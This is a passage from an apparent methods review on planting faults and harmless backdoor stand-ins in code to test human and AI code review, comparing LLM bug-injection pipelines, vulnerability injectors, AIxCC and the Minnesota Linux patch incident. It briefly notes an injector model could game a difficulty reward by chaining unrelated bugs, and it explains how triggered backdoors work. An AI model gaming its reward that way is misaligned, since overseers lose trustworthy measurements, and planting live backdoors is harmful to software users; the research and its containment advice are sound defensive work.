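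The injector did this even though its instructions set a minimum number of files to change. The paper doesn't give the number, but a higher minimum would not have solved the problem. On the email website, changing `==` to `!=` in `find()` and `>=` to `<` in `locked_out()` would satisfy a minimum of two files but produce a merged fault rather than a joint one.

More detailed instructions don't reliably produce bugs that span files either. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) told an agent running Claude Sonnet 4 to separate each bug's cause from its symptom, and suggested that it edit several interacting functions or files. The resulting bugs changed 1.3 files on average. Some may still have been contract violations, which need only one edit, but the researchers didn't count them.

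These instructions also required bugs that nobody could reliably detect by reading the code, only by running it in a debugger. That would ruin a review experiment, because if reviewers who have the whole codebase can't find a fault, dividing the code can't make them do any worse. Instructions for a seeded set should instead require a fault that a careful reader would recognise after seeing both sides of the boundary.

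Models may also make the bug easy to spot. Szalontai, Verebics and colleagues (2026), in *Diff-Based Code Corruption Using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking*, found that models without special training often planted simple, obvious bugs in short programs. They mostly tested small models, but noticed similar problems in DebugBench, an earlier collection of bugs written by GPT-4. Some of its programs contained comments such as "Here is the bug", and 832 of its 1,414 buggy Python programs were not valid Python. Newer models may well avoid these problems, but searching the planted code for such comments is quick.

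### Removing code or reverting past changes

Wei and colleagues replaced plain instruction with two more specific procedures. In the first, the injector removes code:

1. It explores the repository and chooses a set of passing tests that covers at least the required number of files.
2. It deletes pieces of code, or the entire contents of files, in at least that many files.
3. It makes small repairs, for example to imports, so that the program still runs.
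4. It runs the tests again and checks that enough of them now fail.
5. It deletes or weakens some of the tests that would catch the bug.

The other procedure changes the second step. The injector searches the project's history for bug fixes and improvements, then restores older versions of whole files or selected lines. It can combine reversions from several commits.

A review experiment needs the fifth step too, because a reviewer who can run a test that catches the fault doesn't need to read the code. The experimenter would remove that test from the reviewers' copy and keep it as the oracle test. SSR also deletes the project's version history so that the solver can't look up the original code, and reviewers shouldn't have that history either.

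To compare the injection methods, Wei and colleagues trained a model with each and tested it on 1,231 real repair tasks. Plain instruction gave the worst results, removal did better, and a random mix of removal and reversion did best. They report these results only as curves and describe the differences as subtle. The comparison measured how much a model learned from repairing the bugs, not how many of the bugs crossed a boundary.

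Large removals are a poor way to test reviewers. If `normalise()` loses its entire body, anyone who opens file A can see the gap. Small removals can work very well, such as deleting the call to `os.path.basename()` that keeps uploaded pictures in their folder. SSR discourages such small edits by requiring a minimum number of changed files.

Reverting part of a past commit is an easy way to create a missing counterpart. If one commit introduced suspended accounts in both `accounts.py` and `login.py`, reverting only the change to `login.py` lets suspended users log in again, and a developer wrote the faulty line. But a rule requiring at least two changed files would reject this fault, because the reversion changes only one. A better rule for this purpose would require the original commit to have changed both sides of a boundary and the reversion to undo only one.

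SSR restores the changed files one at a time to check that each contributes to the bug ("Proving that the fault fires and that every part is needed" explains what this check can establish). This excludes files changed only as padding, but two unrelated mistakes combined into one bug would still pass.

### Failed repairs as new bugs

Another drawback of bugs made by removal is that the solver mostly has to write the missing code again. Wei and colleagues wanted bugs that look more like the mistakes developers make as they work, so they reused the solver's failures. When the solver submits a repair that doesn't pass all the tests, SSR applies it to the buggy code and presents the result as a new bug. It does this only once per bug, because longer chains of failed repairs would be more likely to repeat existing bugs.

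This could produce good missing counterparts. For example, an injector might plant the email lockout by removing the lower-casing from both files, when other code also needs stored addresses in lower case. A solver that restores only `find()` would get Ann back into her account but leave capitals in the stored addresses, and its repair would look complete to anyone who reads file B. But a failed repair may instead leave the original gap untouched or add an ordinary local mistake. Wei and colleagues didn't report separately what these bugs contributed to training.

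They also rewarded the injector for planting bugs that the solver could repair only some of the time. If *s* is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, the reward is

- −1 if the bug fails the validity checks,
- −0.8 if *s* is 0 or 1,
- 1 − 1.8*s* otherwise.

The reward is therefore 0.775 for a bug repaired in one of eight attempts and −0.575 for one repaired in seven of eight. Rewarding every valid bug equally, regardless of *s*, worked almost as well. The researchers suspected that a single success rate gave the injector too little information about what makes a bug hard.

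Wei and colleagues point out that an injector rewarded for difficulty could also take a shortcut by chaining several moderately difficult bugs together, so that the solver has to repair all of them. If the solver repairs each of three unrelated bugs half the time, it repairs all three only 12.5 percent of the time, so the chain seems much harder than any single bug even though the bugs do not depend on one another. Like any merged fault, such a chain would also bias a comparison in favour of piecewise review.

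### Rewriting code that other components rely on

Both of SSR's procedures start with code to delete or restore, and any effect on other files is incidental. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Hub*, describe a tool from the Chinese company Baidu that starts with the dependency itself. The tool, called Bug Agent, looks for changes that seem reasonable to an engineer but break an unwritten contract. It works in five steps:

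1. It finds code that the tests exercise and that other components depend on, through calls, shared data or settings. It also reads the places where they use that code.
2. It picks a plausible motive for a change, such as better performance, simpler code, newer syntax or consistent style.
3. It rewrites a whole block, such as a loop or a condition, in a way that fits the motive and introduces a subtle fault.
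4. It runs the tests and keeps the rewrite if at least one passing test now fails.
5. It saves the edit along with the test results and the exact software environment, so that others can reproduce the failure.

Suppose the website shows users when they last logged in:

```python
# history.py, original
def logins(user):
    return sorted(user.logins, key=lambda l: l.time, reverse=True)

# history.py, rewritten to simplify the code
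def logins(user):
    return list(user.logins)

# profile.py, unchanged
last_login = logins(user)[0]
```

The site adds each login to the end of the list, so the logins are already in chronological order and the sorting looks unnecessary. But the original function put the newest first and the rewritten one puts the oldest first, so the profile page now shows Ann's first login as her latest. Someone who reads only the finished `history.py` sees a function that returns a user's logins and has no reason to expect a particular order.

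The motive makes this kind of edit convincing. A model told only to break something may just flip an operator, but asking it to simplify a function can lead it to write the sort of code a developer would. Zeng and colleagues suggest changing default values, boundary checks, ordering, storage formats and behaviour that depends on settings, which other files often rely on.

*SWE-Hub* gives no measured results for Bug Agent, so the case for the method rests on its design. The paper does not report how many of Bug Agent's rewrites broke a test, how many files they changed, how often agents repaired them, or how realistic developers found them.

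The acceptance rule also doesn't enforce that design. Zeng and colleagues define the desired failures as ones with a non-local cause or symptom, and say that the failing tests should be in components away from the edit, but the rule accepts a failure in any test, including a test of the rewritten function. A person adapting the method could close this gap by requiring that the edited file's own tests still pass and that a test of another component fails. For `logins()`, a test that counts the entries would pass, and a test of the date on the profile page would fail.

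Even this stricter rule can accept a bad fault, because weak tests may miss a mistake that a reader of the file would notice, as happened with CLING's mutants. It can also reject a good one, because a thorough test of `history.py` might check the order even though nothing in the code explains why the order matters. The location of the failing test helps to choose candidates, but someone then has to read them.

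Bug Agent can also plant what *SWE-Hub* calls co-modification regressions, where reasonable edits to several modules together cause a failure. Edits A' and B' would fit this description. But Bug Agent's acceptance rule only requires running the tests with all the edits in place, not checking that each edit is harmless alone. An accepted fault may therefore be a joint fault, separate bugs combined, or a single bug with an irrelevant second edit.

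Bug Agent loses any fault that the existing tests don't catch. Zeng and colleagues worry that these may be the most serious and subtle faults, and propose that a future version write a new test that passes on the original code and fails on the altered code. This is an oracle test, which anyone building a seeded set has to provide for each fault anyway. The limitation therefore matters less for fifty carefully checked faults than for thousands generated unattended.

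### Keeping the accidents of feature work

All the procedures so far tell a model to do damage. Sonwane and colleagues tried asking for useful work and collecting the accidents. They gave an agent with Claude Sonnet 4 one of 128 Python projects and had it do the following:

1. Choose a suitable new feature.
2. Plan it and write it without breaking anything that already works.
3. Make at least two related changes in different files.

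They then ran the project's existing tests. If a test failed, they kept the code as a buggy version, and a model wrote a bug report from the test's output. If every test passed, the agent went on changing the code.

Here is how such an accident might happen on the website. An agent adds guest accounts, which have no email address:

```python
users.append(User(email=None))               # guests.py, new

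if user.email.lower() == address.lower():    # File B, unchanged
```

`find()` goes through the accounts in order and crashes when it reaches a guest, because `None` has no `lower()`. Anyone who signed up after the first guest can no longer log in. This is a realistic contract violation because `find()` requires every account to have an address, and nothing in `guests.py` shows that requirement.

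The existing tests would probably miss this fault, however, because nobody wrote them with guests in mind. They would catch it only if the new feature also created a guest during a scenario they already cover, such as when someone opened the sign-up page. Collecting accidental faults through existing tests therefore favours features that directly disturb old behaviour.

The table compares the resulting bugs with bugs that models were instructed to write and with two collections of human edits. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real repair tasks that engineers have checked, and R2E-Gym makes bugs by reversing commits.

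| | SWE-bench Verified | R2E-Gym | Instructed bugs | Feature bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files modified, average | 1.2 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 4.2 |
| Net lines changed, average | 5.6 | 36.0 | 12.4 | 415.9 |
| Resolved by Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.8% | 63.5% | 54.6% | 41.4% |

The paper's data give several reasons to doubt that feature bugs are harder because they spread across more files, and that they would therefore make good cross-boundary faults.

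First, most of the extra files are new. In a separate count, Sonwane and colleagues found that feature bugs edited 2.19 existing files on average and created 2.43, while instructed bugs edited 1.50 and created 0.09. The difference in existing files is much smaller than 4.2 against 1.3 suggests, and the instructions for features had required changes in two files anyway. About half of the changed lines were documentation. Most of a feature may work correctly, with the fault in only one line.

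The number of files doesn't predict difficulty well either. R2E-Gym's bugs changed twice as many files as the instructed bugs, but Claude Sonnet 4 repaired more of them. The order of difficulty also depended on which model did the repairs. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 both resolved a smaller share of feature bugs than of instructed ones, with GPT-5 resolving 53.4 percent and 67.8 percent respectively. GPT-4o showed the opposite pattern, resolving 18.5 percent of feature bugs and 13.4 percent of instructed ones.

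Some of the published examples may not be faults. In Faker, a library that generates fake data for testing, the agent seems to have added a new category of data about technology. A test then failed because it compared the available categories with a fixed list that didn't include the new one. In another project, a test failed with a message congratulating the developer on improving the contrast of a colour scheme and asking them to update the stored values. In both cases, the obvious repair is to update the test. If an experimenter seeded these changes, a reviewer would be correct to find nothing wrong with the code.

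Changes to four files are also unusual among real fixes, at least in SWE-bench Verified. Fixes there change an average of 1.2 files (at most 1.25 before rounding). Since every fix changes at least one file, no more than a quarter can have changed two or more, and no more than about 8 percent can have changed four or more. A seeded set made from complete feature patches would look quite different from these fixes.

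The evidence that feature bugs are realistic comes mainly from their variety. When a language model sorted the bugs into ten types, the feature bugs were spread more evenly than the instructed bugs, with a distribution similar to that of human edits. Most of the instructed bugs involved stale state or objects that different parts of a program share by mistake, partly because the instructions had specifically suggested shared state and shared objects.

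Feature work can still supply good material if the experimenter trims it. The experimenter can undo parts of the patch, keep each reversal that leaves the test failing, and stop when undoing any remaining part would make the test pass. On the website, this would remove the guest accounts' welcome page and documentation but keep the line that creates an account without an address. The experimenter then has to decide whether what remains is a fault and whether a reader needs both files to see it.

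### What happened with 2026 models

The BugPilot results come from models released in 2024 and 2025. Sonwane and colleagues expected the method to become less effective as models get better at adding features without breaking anything. In a more recent test, *SWE-at-Scale*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used DeepSeek-V4-Flash to plant bugs by feature addition and by two techniques from SWE-smith. In one, the model edits selected functions or classes to introduce a bug. In the other, it rewrites code from scratch without seeing the original, which often produces accidental mistakes.

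Four models then tried to fix the resulting bugs. The table gives their resolve rates in percent, with SWE-bench Verified for comparison. DeepSeek-V4-Flash planted the bugs in the first three rows.

| Bugs | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5.4-mini | GLM-5.3-Flash | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature addition | 58.6 | 37.9 | 62.1 | 62.1 |
| Code edited on request | 79.9 | 35.8 | 57.8 | 64.0 |
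| Code written from scratch | 67.8 | 25.1 | 47.4 | 56.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 91.8 | 69.6 | 94.0 | 97.0 |

Feature bugs were no longer consistently harder to repair. Only DeepSeek-V4-Flash repaired fewer feature bugs than bugs from either of the other two techniques. The other three models repaired more feature bugs than bugs from code written from scratch, and two of them also repaired more feature bugs than bugs from code edited on request.

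The set of feature bugs may have been very small. Its resolve rates match 17, 11 and 18 fixes out of 29 bugs, so differences of a few points mean little. The repairing models were also mostly light, inexpensive versions, so the results don't show how the strongest models of 2026 would do. Still, the results don't support the idea that feature addition reliably makes harder bugs.

Feature addition also needed far more tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). It used an average of 2.29 million per bug, compared with about 4,500 to 10,200 for editing code on request and 34,900 to 62,800 for writing it from scratch. Chen and colleagues judged the feature bugs highly realistic, but found that the method gave little control over whether a usable bug would appear.

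### Models trained to plant bugs

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, to reverse real bug fixes. They collected 13,407 fixes from 688 Python repositories. For each fix, they used the fixed file as the input and the change back to the buggy version as the desired output. The trained model reads a complete source file and writes a patch that introduces a bug. They accept the patch if an existing test then fails.

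In a second version, SWE-at-Scale+, the trained model describes in words what to change, and another model makes the change. The instructions look like an ordinary request and don't reveal that the result will be a bug, so nothing prompts the second model to leave a comment that points to the fault or to exaggerate the mistake.

To measure realism, three software engineers compared each planted bug with a real one from the same context and chose the one they would be more likely to meet in practice. They chose the planted bug in 55.9 percent of comparisons for SWE-at-Scale and 61.2 percent for SWE-at-Scale+. The best result for writing code from scratch was 51.8 percent. A figure above 50 means the planted bugs seemed more typical than the real ones, so this is good evidence that they look natural, but it doesn't show that they occur in the same proportions as real bugs.

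The bugs were also difficult. The four models in the table above resolved 31.7 to 48.5 percent of the bugs in SWE-at-Scale and 16.8 to 37.0 percent of those in SWE-at-Scale+. Each SWE-at-Scale bug took about 17,450 tokens, less than a hundredth of what a feature bug took.

The model reads only one file, which is the main limitation for cross-boundary work. It can break a contract with another file, as a one-line change to `SESSION_LENGTH` does, but it can't look up what the other file requires. It also can't coordinate two edits in different files that cause a fault only in combination. Chen and colleagues didn't measure how many of their bugs crossed a boundary.

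One way around this is to generate many candidates and select the right ones. In a test with 50 files and 200 attempts per file, 4,749 of the 10,000 patches were usable, and 88 percent of those were distinct. When an untrained model edited code on request, only 62 percent of its usable patches were distinct. An experimenter could keep the patches that pass the edited file's own tests but break another component's, then read them, though nobody has reported how many would remain.

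The division of labour in SWE-at-Scale+ might also help with joint faults. The experimenter, or a model that can see both files, would plan the two edits and describe each as a routine change. Separate sessions would then make the edits. For the email lockout, one session would be asked to stop changing the case of addresses in `normalise()`, and another to simplify the comparison in `find()`. Neither session would have information about the other edit, so its work would be unlikely to hint at it. This extension of the method is untested, and the experimenter would still have to run all four combinations of the edits.

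*SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also trained an injector on reversed repairs, but then continued training it based on how useful its bugs were. The work began with 101 resolved issues from 92 repositories. For each new bug, a "student" model made four attempts at a repair, and a fixed "teacher" model tried the bugs that the student didn't always solve. The injector earned a reward if the student failed every time and the teacher succeeded at least twice, or if the student succeeded only sometimes and the teacher did better.

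This training made the injector's bugs easier to repair. The share of bugs solved in all four attempts rose from 8.7 to 24.0 percent for the student and from 39.1 to 60.0 percent for the teacher. This suited Liang and colleagues, because a student learns little from bugs that nobody can solve. It also shows that training shifts an injector towards whatever its reward measures, and this reward had nothing to do with module or file boundaries.

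An injector's reward should depend on the structure of the fault, for example on which tests fail. It should not depend on whether reviewers find the fault when they see the whole codebase and miss it when each sees only one file, because the experiment is supposed to measure that difference. Faults selected for it would exaggerate how much dividing the code reduces detection.

The study's example patches are only a few lines long, and one shows that a small edit can matter elsewhere. In React Redux, a library that keeps parts of a web page in step with shared data, the injector deleted three lines:

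```javascript
if (previousState !== store.getState()) {
  subscription.notifyNestedSubs()
}
```

These lines notify other components that the data has changed. Without them, a component may keep showing old data even though its own code is correct. Whether their absence counts as a cross-boundary fault depends on how clearly the rest of the file shows that the notification is necessary. Liang and colleagues didn't report how many files their bugs changed or how many of the bugs crossed a boundary.

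Their validity check requires the target tests to fail and a designated group of other tests to keep passing. If the experimenter puts the edited file's own tests in that group, the check can select failures that appear only outside that file.

### Choosing a procedure

Rewriting code that other components rely on is the best starting point for seeding a few dozen contract violations. No measured results support this procedure, but it is the only one here that begins with a dependency, and the experimenter has to check each fault anyway. Reverting one side of a past commit is better for missing counterparts. For joint faults, no published procedure is enough by itself, because none confirms that each edit is harmless without the others.

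Token use matters less than it may seem when only fifty bugs are needed. A trained injector would use under a million tokens to produce them and feature addition about 115 million, but with either method the human work of reading and testing the candidates is likely to be a large part of the expense. A method that uses few tokens but produces mostly local mistakes can therefore cost more overall.

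| Procedure | Cost per bug | Control over the boundary | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | About 4,500 to 10,200 tokens when a model edits selected code | Low, unless the instructions name the contract to break | Low: often a one-line change, sometimes with telltale comments |
| Removing code | No published figure; an agent session and test runs | Moderate: the experimenter can choose which check to remove | Low for large gaps, higher for a single missing check |
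| Reverting past changes | No published figure; an agent session and test runs | High if one commit changed both sides | High: developers once wrote the restored code |
| Rewriting code that others rely on | No published figure; an agent session and test runs | High: the procedure starts from the dependency | Plausible by design, but unmeasured |
| Adding a feature | About 2.29 million tokens | Low: the location and effect are accidental | High in origin, but patches are large and some only make tests outdated |
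| Trained injector | About 17,450 tokens, plus the cost of training | Low: SWE-at-Scale sees one file at a time | High: engineers preferred its bugs to real ones in 56 to 61 percent of comparisons |

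## Planting harmless stand-ins for deliberate backdoors

The procedures in the last section keep an altered program only if a test that used to pass now fails. A program with a backdoor would not meet that condition, because it still works for everyone who doesn't know about the backdoor. *ROSA* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and colleagues, 2025) defines a code-level backdoor as access that someone has programmed into the code and concealed there. A user who knows the right input, here called the trigger, gains privileges or resources that the program should refuse. Attackers have put backdoors into popular open-source projects, including the programming language PHP and the compression tool xz.

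Experimenters plant every seeded fault on purpose, but a seeded backdoor represents sabotage rather than a programmer's mistake. It consists of a trigger and a forbidden effect. The 60-second session represents a mistake, and it affects every user.

Nobody can tell from the code alone whether a backdoor was deliberate. Kokkonis and colleagues also count unintentional backdoors, such as debugging access that a developer forgot to remove, and a saboteur could have written the same lines. Suppose `policy.py` on the email website lists who may export user data, and `export.py` makes an exception for one address. The exception is a feature if the address is on the list and a backdoor otherwise, so a reviewer who has only `export.py` can't tell which it is. The record of a seeded backdoor should therefore specify the forbidden effect and the rule that forbids it, but not the motive.

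### Testing for the forbidden effect

Kokkonis and colleagues illustrate the testing problem with `sudo`, a Unix command that lets one user run commands as another. An attacker could add a few lines that accept the password "let_me_in" from anyone. The program doesn't crash, and its tests still pass unless one uses that password. An oracle test for a backdoor therefore has to supply the trigger and check for the forbidden effect.

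Here is a stand-in for a backdoor in `export.py`. The sound version has only the last line of the function.

```python
def may_export(user):
    if user.email == "seed07@example.org":              # trigger
        log.write("SEED07: export would be allowed")    # inert effect
    return user.role == "staff"
```

A real backdoor would return `True` for that address. This one writes a marker to a log and still refuses the export. The marker represents the forbidden effect, so the test looks for it:

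```python
def test_no_exception_for_visitors():
    log.clear()
    visitor = User(email="seed07@example.org", role="visitor")
    may_export(visitor)
    assert "SEED07" not in log.read()
```

The test passes on the sound code and fails on the seeded code. When rerun with Ann's address, it should pass on both, which shows that the effect depends on the trigger. The project's existing tests should also pass on both versions. If one fails, the edit has broken something else, and a reviewer might object to that instead of the seeded fault.

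ROSA, a tool that searches for backdoors whose triggers are unknown, also compares inputs that the program should treat alike. It collects a varied sample of inputs, then generates many more, pairs each with a similar input from the sample, and compares the requests the program makes to the operating system. Two wrong passwords should lead to much the same requests, so if one makes `sudo` run a command, ROSA reports it. Kokkonis and colleagues tested ROSA on seven authentic and ten synthetic backdoors, with ten eight-hour runs for each. It detected all 17, in an hour and a half on average, though a person had to check an average of seven suspicious behaviours. An experimenter who already knows the trigger can skip the search and make a single comparison.

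### Inert effects and containment

The inert effect is the most important precaution because it still works if all the others fail. If the seeded code leaks, sending the trigger only writes a marker line to a log. The marker should go to a local file and contain no user data.

The seeded code belongs in an isolated copy of the repository from which no one can send changes back to the original. The copy should contain no working passwords or customer records, and it should run on a machine with no more network access than the experiment needs. Isolation also protects the project's maintainers, because a conscientious reviewer, human or AI agent, might otherwise report a planted fault to them as a real one.

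Someone who isn't reviewing the code should keep a sealed record of every edit: the exact change, the version it applies to, the trigger, the forbidden effect and the oracle test. The experimenter can also compute a cryptographic hash of the record, a short code that changes if the record does. Giving the hash to a third party before the review starts prevents anyone from redefining a seed unnoticed after seeing the results.

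Afterwards the experimenter reverses each edit, compares the files with the untouched original and reruns the oracle tests, which should all pass. The experimenter can then delete the seeded copies, along with compiled programs, backups and any copies that reviewers made. The record is enough to rebuild the set if somebody questions the results.

A reviewer who reads a visible marker such as "SEED07" knows that somebody planted the line. A marked stand-in therefore can't show how often people would notice a real backdoor, though it can still show whether a tool reaches the trigger or whether a reviewer knows which rule the effect would break. An ordinary contract violation or data-path fault is usually a better way to test whether dividing the code hides faults. It can let the wrong person into an account just as a backdoor would, and planting it doesn't require anyone to imitate a saboteur.

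### Injection pipelines and how they check their output

Security researchers also plant vulnerabilities in bulk, mostly to train and test detectors. *AVIATOR* (Lbath, Amini and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline for C and C++ that divides the work among nine language-model agents and four conventional tools. The pipeline starts with a sound function and a type of weakness from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue.

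1. One agent works out what the function does and where outside data might enter it.
2. A tool retrieves the catalogue's description of the weakness.
3. A second agent lists whatever currently prevents that weakness, such as a check on a length.
4. A third agent rewrites the function, guided by similar pairs of sound and vulnerable code, and a fourth tidies the result.
5. A tool compares the two versions and sends the function back if only spaces or comments have changed.
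6. Other agents review the change with the help of Cppcheck, a static analysis tool. They can repair the result or start again, up to a limit of ten attempts.

None of these steps runs the function. To measure success, Lbath and colleagues used ESBMC, a tool that tries to prove whether code can go wrong, on small self-contained functions. Larger functions from real projects depend on definitions elsewhere, so ESBMC couldn't check them, and experienced security researchers judged a sample of 100 by hand instead. Between 91 and 95 percent of the injections succeeded, depending on the collection.

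That is a good rate for training data, but in a set of fifty seeds it would leave about two to five that aren't faults. A reviewer who correctly passed one of them would be marked as having missed a fault. Success is also defined locally, by whether the weakness exists within the function body. If AVIATOR removes a length check that every caller also performs, the function may look vulnerable although the program is safe.

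*Beyond Single Bugs* (Pushkar, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) has weaker checks. The researchers used a language model, Qwen2.5-32B, to identify which of 25 common weaknesses each source file could plausibly contain, and then to rewrite the file to include one, three, five or nine of them. The files were 7,500 to 10,000 tokens long and written in C, C++, Python or JavaScript. The paper describes no step that compiles or runs the result, or confirms that the requested weaknesses are there.

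This makes their main finding hard to interpret. Llama-3.3-70B, the model they rated best, found 94.4 percent of the weaknesses in C files meant to contain one each, but only 46.4 percent in files meant to contain nine. It may have stopped looking after the first few, as they suggest, or the injector may have planted fewer than nine. Qwen2.5-32B, which was the injector, found just 14.6 percent of the weaknesses in the C files meant to contain nine, which fits either explanation. The published tables also need checking, because the figures for Mistral-Small are identical to four decimal places in C and Python.

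AVIATOR works on one function at a time and the multi-vulnerability benchmark on one file, so neither can show that a fault depends on code elsewhere. Their output could supply candidates for a seeded set, but each candidate would need its own oracle test in the complete program.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

The largest recent exercise in planting flaws in whole projects was the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), which the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025. Teams built systems that had to find and repair vulnerabilities in real open-source software without human help. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) report in *SoK* that the organisers of the final wrote most of the flaws by hand, modelling them on past ones. Because these flaws were new, language models could not have seen the answers in training. Each team's system ran on an isolated network and could reach only the competition's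 interface, the components needed to build the software, and language models.

DARPA (2024) published the number of flaws found and patched in the semifinal, and AIxCC slides give the total. The figures for the final come from DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025).

| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
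| Patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Real flaws also found | 1 | 18 |

DARPA first gave the number of flaws planted in the final as 70 and later corrected it to 63. Even the organisers of a well-funded competition can miscount the flaws they plant, which is a good argument for a sealed record. Zhang and colleagues also count 25 real flaws in the final instead of 18. The teams' discoveries went to the projects' maintainers. Anyone who seeds real software needs a similar arrangement, with each discovery first checked against the record so that no planted flaw is reported as real.

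The high score in the final doesn't measure how well the systems could connect distant pieces of code. It combines the discoveries of all seven teams. To prove it had found a flaw, a system submitted an input that made the program misbehave, typically by crashing. An ordinary fuzzer run by Zhang and colleagues found 34 of the 63 flaws without any understanding of the code. Five of the 63 were the same mistake repeated within one large function.

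Zhang and colleagues also gave two fairly simple repair agents the inputs that triggered the flaws, and between them the agents correctly patched 36. The researchers describe these as basic repairs, where the crash report showed the cause and the fix required no reasoning across functions or files. Their examples include three planted backdoors that carried a "flag" string and only needed deleting. Such labels make a planted backdoor safe to handle, but these three cases provide very little evidence about finding backdoors in general.

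The repairs also show that passing tests is weak evidence of a correct fix. Among patches that passed every automatic check, human reviewers rejected 38 percent of one agent's and 46 percent of the other's. One common mistake was to suppress the crash where it appeared without fixing its cause elsewhere in the code. An experiment that asks reviewers to fix a cross-boundary fault will probably need people to grade the fixes.

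### Why seeds must stay out of live projects

In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota used false names to send deliberately flawed patches to the developers of the Linux kernel, to study whether reviewers would catch the flaws. The University of Minnesota's *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021), which three of the researchers signed, says they did not ask permission because the maintainers would then have been "on the lookout" for the patches. The letter apologises for not asking and for wasting the reviewers' time, and states that none of the three incorrect patches entered the code.

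The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board gave the kernel developers' account in a report, which Lu (2021) quotes in full beneath the university's reply in *Re: Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident*. The board agrees that developers caught or ignored every invalid patch, but it differs from the university over a fourth patch, which the researchers had meant to be flawed but which was in fact correct. Lu's reply says all four were stopped at review, whereas the board found that a maintainer had accepted the correct one. According to the board, the researchers had misunderstood how the kernel's drivers work. One seed in four was therefore not a fault, which a proper oracle test should have revealed before anyone saw the patch.

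The greater harm came in April 2021, when people from the university sent more poor-quality patches. Many developers assumed this was another trick, though the university maintains the patches were sincere. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, asked the community to stop accepting the university's work, and developers re-examined 435 earlier commits. They judged 349 correct and found 39 that still needed fixing. The researchers withdrew their paper. Cook (2021), who co-wrote the board report, gave a personal view in the email *Re*, agreeing that an earlier message about "bad faith" commits could have distinguished the intentional flaws more clearly from honest mistakes.

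The three invalid patches were too few to estimate a detection rate, but they cast doubt on years of mostly sound work. One reviewer also spent time teaching someone who seemed to be a beginner but already knew the patch was bad. The Linux kernel documentation's *Researcher Guidelines* now require researchers to get developers' explicit agreement before experimenting on them. They also prohibit intentionally flawed patches, partly because these put the kernel's users at risk.

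Reviewers can give consent without being told where the seeds are. Weinberg's programmers could know that their program contained planted errors while somebody else kept the list. Reviewers can likewise agree to work on an isolated copy in which some code may be faulty. The researchers' worry about forewarned reviewers was still reasonable, because such reviewers will probably be more alert than usual, and their detection rate may overstate what happens in everyday work. This matters less when comparing whole and piecewise review, because both groups get the same warning.

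When a company seeds its own code, the employer's permission may cover its staff. The fake phishing emails that companies send to their own employees are a similar case. A commenter under LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), a news item for Linux developers, defended the Minnesota study by comparing it to these emails. Another replied that someone senior has authorised the emails and that staff have usually accepted monitoring as a condition of their work. Volunteers on a public project have not agreed to such monitoring.

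### Publishing the set or keeping it private

Publishing the seeds lets other people check that each one behaves as recorded. AIxCC's *Open Source Archive* offers the competition's challenges for anyone to test and build on. *AIxCC curl details* (2025), a blog post about one of the programs used in the final, examines how the organisers inserted their flaws. A public set also means that later researchers don't have to start from scratch. Kokkonis and colleagues built their public benchmark because earlier reports of backdoors were scarce and often referred to lost samples or to devices that are hard to obtain.

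However, language models may have trained on a published set, as they may have on Juliet. AIxCC's organisers wrote new flaws to avoid this, but that protects only the systems that competed before the release. Publishing working flaws in real software also gives people code they could misuse, and the discussion around a seed can expose its reviewers. The Minnesota researchers at first withheld their incorrect patches because the public threads would have identified the developers who replied. They released the details after asking for those developers' consent.

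For most seeded sets, experimenters should keep everything private until the comparison is over, then publish the accidental faults with their oracle tests, holding some back to test later models. They can also publish backdoor stand-ins with inert effects, clearly labelled, but if a set contains one that actually grants access, they should publish only the test results and a general description.

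## Proving that the fault fires and that every part is needed

One of the four patches that the Minnesota researchers meant to be flawed turned out to be correct. A language model or a person planting faults can make the same mistake. Before adding a fault to a seeded set, someone has to run the code and confirm that it fails. A joint fault needs further runs to confirm that none of its parts does harm without the others.

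### Five checks in order

1. The sound code passes the oracle test and the rest of the project's tests.
2. The faulty code builds and starts.
3. The oracle test fails on the faulty code, in the way the experimenter expected.
4. Every other test still passes on the faulty code.
5. Repeated runs of both versions give the same results.

The order matters because each check relies on the ones before it. If the oracle test already fails on the sound code, its failure on the faulty code is no evidence of a fault. If the faulty code doesn't build, every test fails, and the third check seems to succeed.

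"Sound" means only that the tests pass. *Mining Bug Repositories for Multi Fault Programs* (2025) reports an average of 9.2 faults per version across 311 program versions from Defects4J, a collection of Java bugs that mostly identifies one bug per version. A project chosen for seeding will probably contain unknown faults too, and a report of one of them is not a false alarm.

For the fourth check, it helps to sort the tests as *SWE-Hub* does, into a pass-to-fail set (tests that pass on the original code and fail on the altered code) and a pass-to-pass set (tests that pass on both). The experimenter should be able to explain every pass-to-fail test as an effect of the seeded fault. Those tests all become oracle tests, and reviewers shouldn't have them. If an unrelated test fails, the edit has done something unplanned and needs changing.

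SWE-Hub also tests each candidate in a fresh container, an isolated copy of the software environment. Otherwise, compiled files or cached packages left over from one candidate could affect the next. The same precaution is worth taking with a joint fault, because several versions of the same few files run one after another.

### Faults that stop the program from running

*RepoDebug* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows why the second check is necessary. To test how well language models debug code from whole repositories, Liu and colleagues planted errors in 63 projects in eight programming languages by making rule-based edits to the code's syntax trees. They describe some of the errors as spanning files.

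Their example of a cross-file error is an altered import line in a Java file. The original line imports a class called `VectorStoreRecordCollection`, and the altered line names a different class. If the file still uses the original class, the compiler will report that it can't find that class, so nobody has to review the code to discover the error, even though it involves two files.

Only about 5 percent of the injected bugs compiled without an immediate failure, which is not surprising, since 53 percent of the errors in the collection are syntax errors such as a missing bracket. Even a bug that compiles may be obvious. In one example, the method `isCatalogVisible()` returns `istalogVisible`, which anyone reading that line would take for a typo.

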